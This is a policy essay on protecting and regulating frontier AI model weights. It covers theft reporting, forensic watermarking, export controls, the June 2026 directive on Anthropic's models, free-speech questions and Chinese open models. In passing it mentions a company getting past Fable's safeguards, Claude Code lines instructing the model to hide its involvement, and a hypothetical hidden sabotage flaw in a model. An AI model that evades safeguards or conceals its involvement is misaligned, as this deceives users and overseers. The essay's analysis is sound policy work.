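New York and Illinois would hear about the theft up to 43 days after the company discovered it, and California up to 55 days. If the company expected another attack, it would have to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of learning about the first. But a warning would have been most useful in March, when hospitals could have prepared for the attack and other developers could have checked whether the same gang had got into their systems. The company might call the FBI at once anyway, especially if it hoped to save its trade-secret rights, but it might keep quiet to protect its reputation.

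Lawmakers had some reason to wait for harm before requiring a report, since large companies face attempted break-ins all the time and a small state office can't investigate every one. But confirmed thefts of a frontier model's weights should be very rare, so requiring companies to report each one would create little work.

### Tracing a stolen copy

In the hospital case, investigators would first have to establish that the gang used the stolen model. If they seize the gang's files, a forensic watermark can help. To make one, the developer changes the weights very slightly in a secret pattern, using a different pattern for each copy. Mistral recognised Miqu by such a watermark.

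Suppose that it raises some weights by a small amount *ε* and lowers others by the same amount. The pattern *m* is +1 for every raised weight and −1 for every lowered one. When a suspicious file turns up, the developer calculates

score = average of *m* × (weight in the file − original weight).

The score will be close to *ε* for the marked copy and close to zero for an unrelated pattern. If someone has fine-tuned the file since, the extra changes act much like random noise and mostly cancel out in the average. Averaging over a million weights shrinks random noise by a factor of √1,000,000 = 1,000. If the typical change from fine-tuning were 100 times as large as *ε*, the error in the score would be about a tenth of *ε*.

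In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of changing a model to reduce the risk from theft. They found forensic watermarks the most attractive because they were inexpensive and reasonably robust. A watermark can also show which copy the thief took, and so where the developer's security failed. But it doesn't prevent theft, and it is useless until someone obtains the stolen file. If a government kept a stolen model on its own servers, the developer would have nothing to test.

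### Guarding what a rival may publish

These laws can require one company to guard weights very similar to those another company gives away. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, for example, but anyone can download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at building exploits. If a gang had stolen Mythos and injured someone with it, Anthropic would have had to report the theft to California. If the gang had used GLM-5.3 instead, there would have been no theft to report. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised a situation in which one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

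The American state laws do little about such a release. They treat publishing weights as one way of deploying a model, so a frontier developer must issue a transparency report, and a large one must include a summary of its risk assessments. A company could accurately describe a serious danger in that report and still publish the weights the same day.

One argument for treating the publication and theft of a model differently is that the developer consents only to publication. That is a good reason for trade-secret law to distinguish them, but a weak one for a safety law, because a hospital patient harmed by misuse of the model agreed to neither.

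Testing is a better reason, because a developer can test a model and make it safer before publishing it, which a thief won't do. The benefit depends on how well the developer does this, and GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even after Z.ai's extra work.

The most convincing argument for strict protection is that the models worth stealing are usually more capable than any the public can download, so a thief gains abilities that nobody could get lawfully. This argument holds only while the lead lasts, which is currently a few months for most abilities. The EU Code exempts models that a public one has overtaken for the same reason. Developers should compare models skill by skill, because a developer who looked only at overall scores might stop guarding a model that was still unusually good at hacking.

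Critics can reply that a law against catastrophes should depend on what people can do with a file, not on how they got it. If a model is dangerous enough for the state to worry about its theft, the state should also worry about its publication. If publishing it is acceptable, then guarding an equally capable model mainly protects the owner's income, which isn't the purpose of a safety law. The present rules also put the heavier burden on the more cautious company, because a developer can end its duty to guard an old model by uploading the weights. In the United States, it can do this without first showing that the risk is acceptable.

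This criticism is largely right about models that open models have already matched. It is much weaker for a model with a clear lead, because no rival has published anything comparable, so a theft would make a real difference. The American laws require too little for these leading models. A company should have to report a confirmed theft within days, as signatories of the EU Code already do, while there is still time to prepare for an attack.

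## Can governments restrict the publication of weights?

Under the American state laws, a developer can describe a model's dangers in a report and publish the weights the same day. A national government could forbid the publication. US officials have mostly considered export controls, the rules that require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Publishing weights on a public website exports them everywhere at once, because people in any country can download them. But the export rules exempt almost everything that is already public, and a court might see a ban on publishing weights as censorship.

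### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The first official advice came in July 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

Six months later, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department put weights under export control for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories were exempt if they met security conditions. The bureau, which runs the department's export controls,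 planned to refuse most licence applications.

Published weights needed no licence. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with that much computation, and judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights to small firms and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. Foreign customers could still use American models online.

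Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, as the bureau acknowledged. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so a model of that design would reach the threshold only after training on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

Developers of large open models have typically reported well under 50 trillion. A company could therefore have built a closed model much like K3 and exported its weights without a licence.

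Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it was rescinding the rule, so the licence requirement for weights never took practical effect.

### The directive of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

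The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that were present in other public models. Neither side released enough detail for outsiders to decide who was right.

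The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreigners of every nationality. For foreigners inside the United States, the export rules also cover only the "release" of technology or source code, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as an inspection that reveals the technology or an exchange of it. Fable's customers see the model's answers but not its weights, so their access may not count as a release.

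The export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the program's source. This weakens a reply the government could make, that customers can distil a model from enough answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal-technology company sued over the directive on 23 June, but the department lifted it a week later.

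The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release. The department had used a legally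 doubtful order to obtain this advance review of future models, which it had no clear power to demand.

The order worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off. As Tech Policy Press explains, the weights of such models stay on American servers while customers abroad get "access to capability". If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the order would not have affected people who had already downloaded them.

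Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and promoted it as a model that anyone could run without borders getting in the way. They see the release as a response to the directive. Z.ai can hardly have prepared a model overnight, so the directive more likely affected the advertising than the decision to publish.

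### Advance review, and the argument over Chinese models

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models' hacking abilities before release. The detailed framework was due in August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in mid-October that the government still had not published it, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. Although the review is formally voluntary, companies have a strong reason to take part after seeing Anthropic lose its two best products for more than two weeks.

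If the reports are right, the government reviews closed models, which could still be switched off after release, but exempts open models, which nobody could recall. The exemption does little harm while American open models trail both closed models and Chinese open ones. It would be much harder to defend if an American company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

The argument over Chinese models began in July, around the release of Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press reports that administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. In *open weights*, a collection of his Techdirt posts, Masnick (2026) compares the officials' reasoning to the case for banning TikTok. Much of the industry signed Nvidia's letter against restrictions, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also opposed a ban.

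Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A commentary in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build their own.

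In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. In early December, people in the United States could still lawfully download and run Chinese models. American hosts offered them openly, and in one week of late November, Chinese models processed more than half of OpenRouter's tokens.

Export controls are a poor tool for a ban on foreign models because they restrict what leaves the country. Z.ai has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025. The listing limits what Americans may send to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. A 2019 executive order on technology from "foreign adversaries" would fit better because it covers imports. But the order relies on an emergency-powers law that protects trade in "informational materials", which might include weights.

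In 2020 federal judges relied on that protection when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a law aimed at the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, mainly because TikTok could give China data about millions of Americans. That reasoning would not apply to Kimi K3 running on an American company's servers, since using it there sends nothing to China.

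### Would a leak free a controlled model?

The exemption for published weights in the 2025 rule relied on a definition that is still in force. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export rules once it has become "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The two exceptions are some published encryption software and files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun.

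In an FAQ also titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that copyright is not a restriction on dissemination in this sense, so a model can count as published even if its developer claims copyright in it. Weights that a company sends only to approved researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, would not count. The bureau adds that the rules do not cover technology that the export itself makes public, so a developer does not need a licence to upload the weights in the first place.

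The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have used this exemption against the June directive. That argument seems unlikely to succeed for a hosted model like Fable, because the public could buy its answers without being able to obtain the model itself.

The definition requires that the material be available to the public, but it does not specify who must have made it available. Someone raised this problem when the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the definition. In the final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the bureau agreed that the wording did not address "information posted by someone other than the rightful owner". It replied that other laws cover such cases, and confirmed that published technology and software are outside the export rules. Another person objected that a brief posting on an obscure website might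 meet the definition, but the bureau did not change the wording.

At the same time, the State Department proposed a stricter definition for material about military technology, which would not count as public if somebody had released it without official authorisation. The bureau put nothing similar into its own rule. In its published answers, it even says that researchers may export a paper whose release breaks an agreement with a government sponsor, although they remain responsible for breaking the agreement.

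If someone with no right to publish a controlled model leaked it, export controls would probably stop applying to the model once anyone could download it. The leaker could still have broken the law. A person who causes the release of controlled technology to a foreigner needs the same permission as an exporter, so a spy who gave controlled weights to a foreign government before posting them would have broken the export rules. It is less clear whether an employee who uploaded the weights straight to a public website would have broken those rules, because the upload itself makes the weights public. Trade-secret law would apply to that employee either way.

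Under the 2025 rule, one leak could have exempted many models. The rule exempted closed models that were less capable than the best "published" one, and it used this same definition of "published". If five companies each had a closed model above the threshold and the best of the five leaked, that model would have become exempt, and the other four probably would have too, even though they had not leaked. The European Union's Code of Practice has a similar flaw, since developers do not have to secure a model that is less capable than a downloadable one.

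Since May 2025, no entry on the US control list has covered weights, so this problem will matter only if the government adds one. Officials could then add leaked weights to the exceptions, which already include the gun files. American companies would have to stop sending the leaked files to foreign customers, but officials would have no practical way to control the copies already abroad.

### Are weights speech?

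In the 1990s, the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, became the main legal basis for challenging export controls on software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department would not let him publish the source code or the paper that explained it. Bernstein sued and won, and in 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

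The court soon withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often followed its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that source code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. Even if weights are speech, a ban on publishing them could be lawful.

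*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights have a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because programmers can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading its weights. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds that no human writes a model's weights.

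A Lawfare essay takes the opposite view. It describes language models as "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a good claim to be pure speech because of how developers make them and the material they use. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling reason for a restriction and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. If weights are mainly functional, the government needs only an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression and a restriction no greater than that aim requires.

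The functional argument is the better one. People who download weights want a working program, and few expect to learn what the developer thinks, even though the developer may have built the model from human writing. Rozenshtein accepts an exception for users, who may have a right to run a model as they have a right to play a video game. He considered this a minor problem in 2024 because most people used closed models or used a model through the cloud. Open-weight models now process most of OpenRouter's tokens, and the hosts can offer them only because they have the weights. A broad ban on publishing weights would therefore take much more from users than it would have in 2024.

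The outcome would also depend on the kind of ban. A rule against publishing any model that can build working exploits by itself would target a dangerous function and not affect most models. A ban on all Chinese weights would cover a harmless speech-recognition model as well as GLM-5.3. If officials defended that ban by citing Chinese models' answers about politics, they would be restricting ideas they object to, which courts very rarely allow.

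In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, gives an idea of what such protections could involve. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. Lutnick's June letter offered no comparable protections. It set no public standard or deadline, and he could change its terms whenever he liked.

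Vagle's proposal makes sense even for people who think weights are plainly not speech. A system with such protections would be more likely to survive a lawsuit, and developers would know what they had to prove. The proposal's main weakness is that a judge with no technical training might have to assess secret evidence about hacking or biology within days.

### Passing on what somebody else stole

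Governments may also want to punish people who had no part in a theft but helped to spread the stolen model. The leading case on this is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had secretly recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during a pay dispute. The recording reached a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who broadcast it, although federal law prohibited people from disclosing a call they had reason to know was illegally intercepted. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Vopper because he had not taken part in the interception, he had obtained the recording lawfully, and the call concerned a matter of public importance.

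A journalist who received the invented engineer's report on a faulty weapons monitor would be in a strong legal position under this ruling, as long as she had not helped take it. So would a reporter who quoted the few lines of Claude Code that instructed the model to hide its involvement.

*Bartnicki* would offer much less protection to someone who reposts weights. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether the same protection applies to trade secrets. California's highest court considered that question in 2003, in the case of Andrew Bunner, who had reposted the DVD program. It held that a court could order him to take the program down if it was still secret, because its technical details added nothing to public debate. Bunner won the following year only because the program was no longer secret. The public can learn even less from weights than from that program's source code.

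Vopper had also obtained his recording lawfully, whereas a person who knowingly downloads weights that are still secret may break trade-secret law just by downloading them. Someone who posted a model to prove that its developer had lied could at least argue that the post concerned a matter of public importance, but a judge would probably ask why publishing the test results was not enough.

Once the weights are common knowledge, the trade-secret argument against sharing them no longer applies. To restrict publication, the government would then need a law based on the model's danger. A court would probably judge that law by what the file does, as the court in *Corley* did with the ban on the DVD code.

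### China's approach

China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does, but its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. But the 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, and on their face they do not require permission to upload weights for people elsewhere.

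The Chinese government could restrict the publication of weights by adding them to its list of technologies that companies may not export freely. In 2020 it added several AI techniques to that list, including the kind of personalised recommendation that TikTok uses.

Some Chinese developers already limit their models' capabilities or the release of their weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Both companies cited safety. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, one of its largest. It has an obvious commercial reason, since it sells access to its closed models. None of these decisions is evidence of a government order.

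Open releases win China influence abroad, which gives Beijing a good reason to let them continue. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, for example, and so does K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates. But the government has overruled its companies' immediate interests before. When Washington allowed limited sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. If officials concluded that the best Chinese models were too dangerous or too valuable to give away, they could probably stop new releases quickly.

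### Could a ban work once copies are abroad?

A ban may aim to protect the people who use a model or to keep the model away from attackers. Copies abroad matter far more for the second aim. Suppose the US government feared that a Chinese model had a hidden flaw that could sabotage a power station. It could forbid American electricity companies from using the model, and most would obey. Copies still held in Brazil would not make that ban less effective.

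Keeping a published model from attackers is nearly impossible. American hosts and businesses would comply with a ban, as businesses did when they avoided the leaked LLaMA, and the hosts of a model as large as Kimi K3 would be easy to find. But criminals could rent a server in another country, so the ban would mainly affect lawful users, such as the Hugging Face investigators who relied on GLM-5.2.

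The US government can still stop an American company from publishing a model, but for most current models that would achieve little, because people can already download a better one. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public.

A ban would matter more for a closed model with a clear lead. If Anthropic had wanted to publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and the government had blocked it, the public would have waited about two months for an open model of similar overall ability, and probably longer for one as good at hacking.

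Governments can also restrict what people need to train and run models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious one, because weights can cross a border in seconds, but a server that can run Kimi K3 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of chip controls. That doesn't prove the controls failed, since nobody knows how fast those developers would have advanced with unlimited chips. However, chip controls do nothing about smaller models that run on a laptop.

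Neither the United States nor China can stop the other's developers from publishing weights. Limiting the most dangerous models would therefore require an agreement between the two governments, probably based on tests for particular abilities such as building exploits or helping to make a virus. The agreement would have to be in force before the first such model came out, because one release from either country would make the weights available to everyone.
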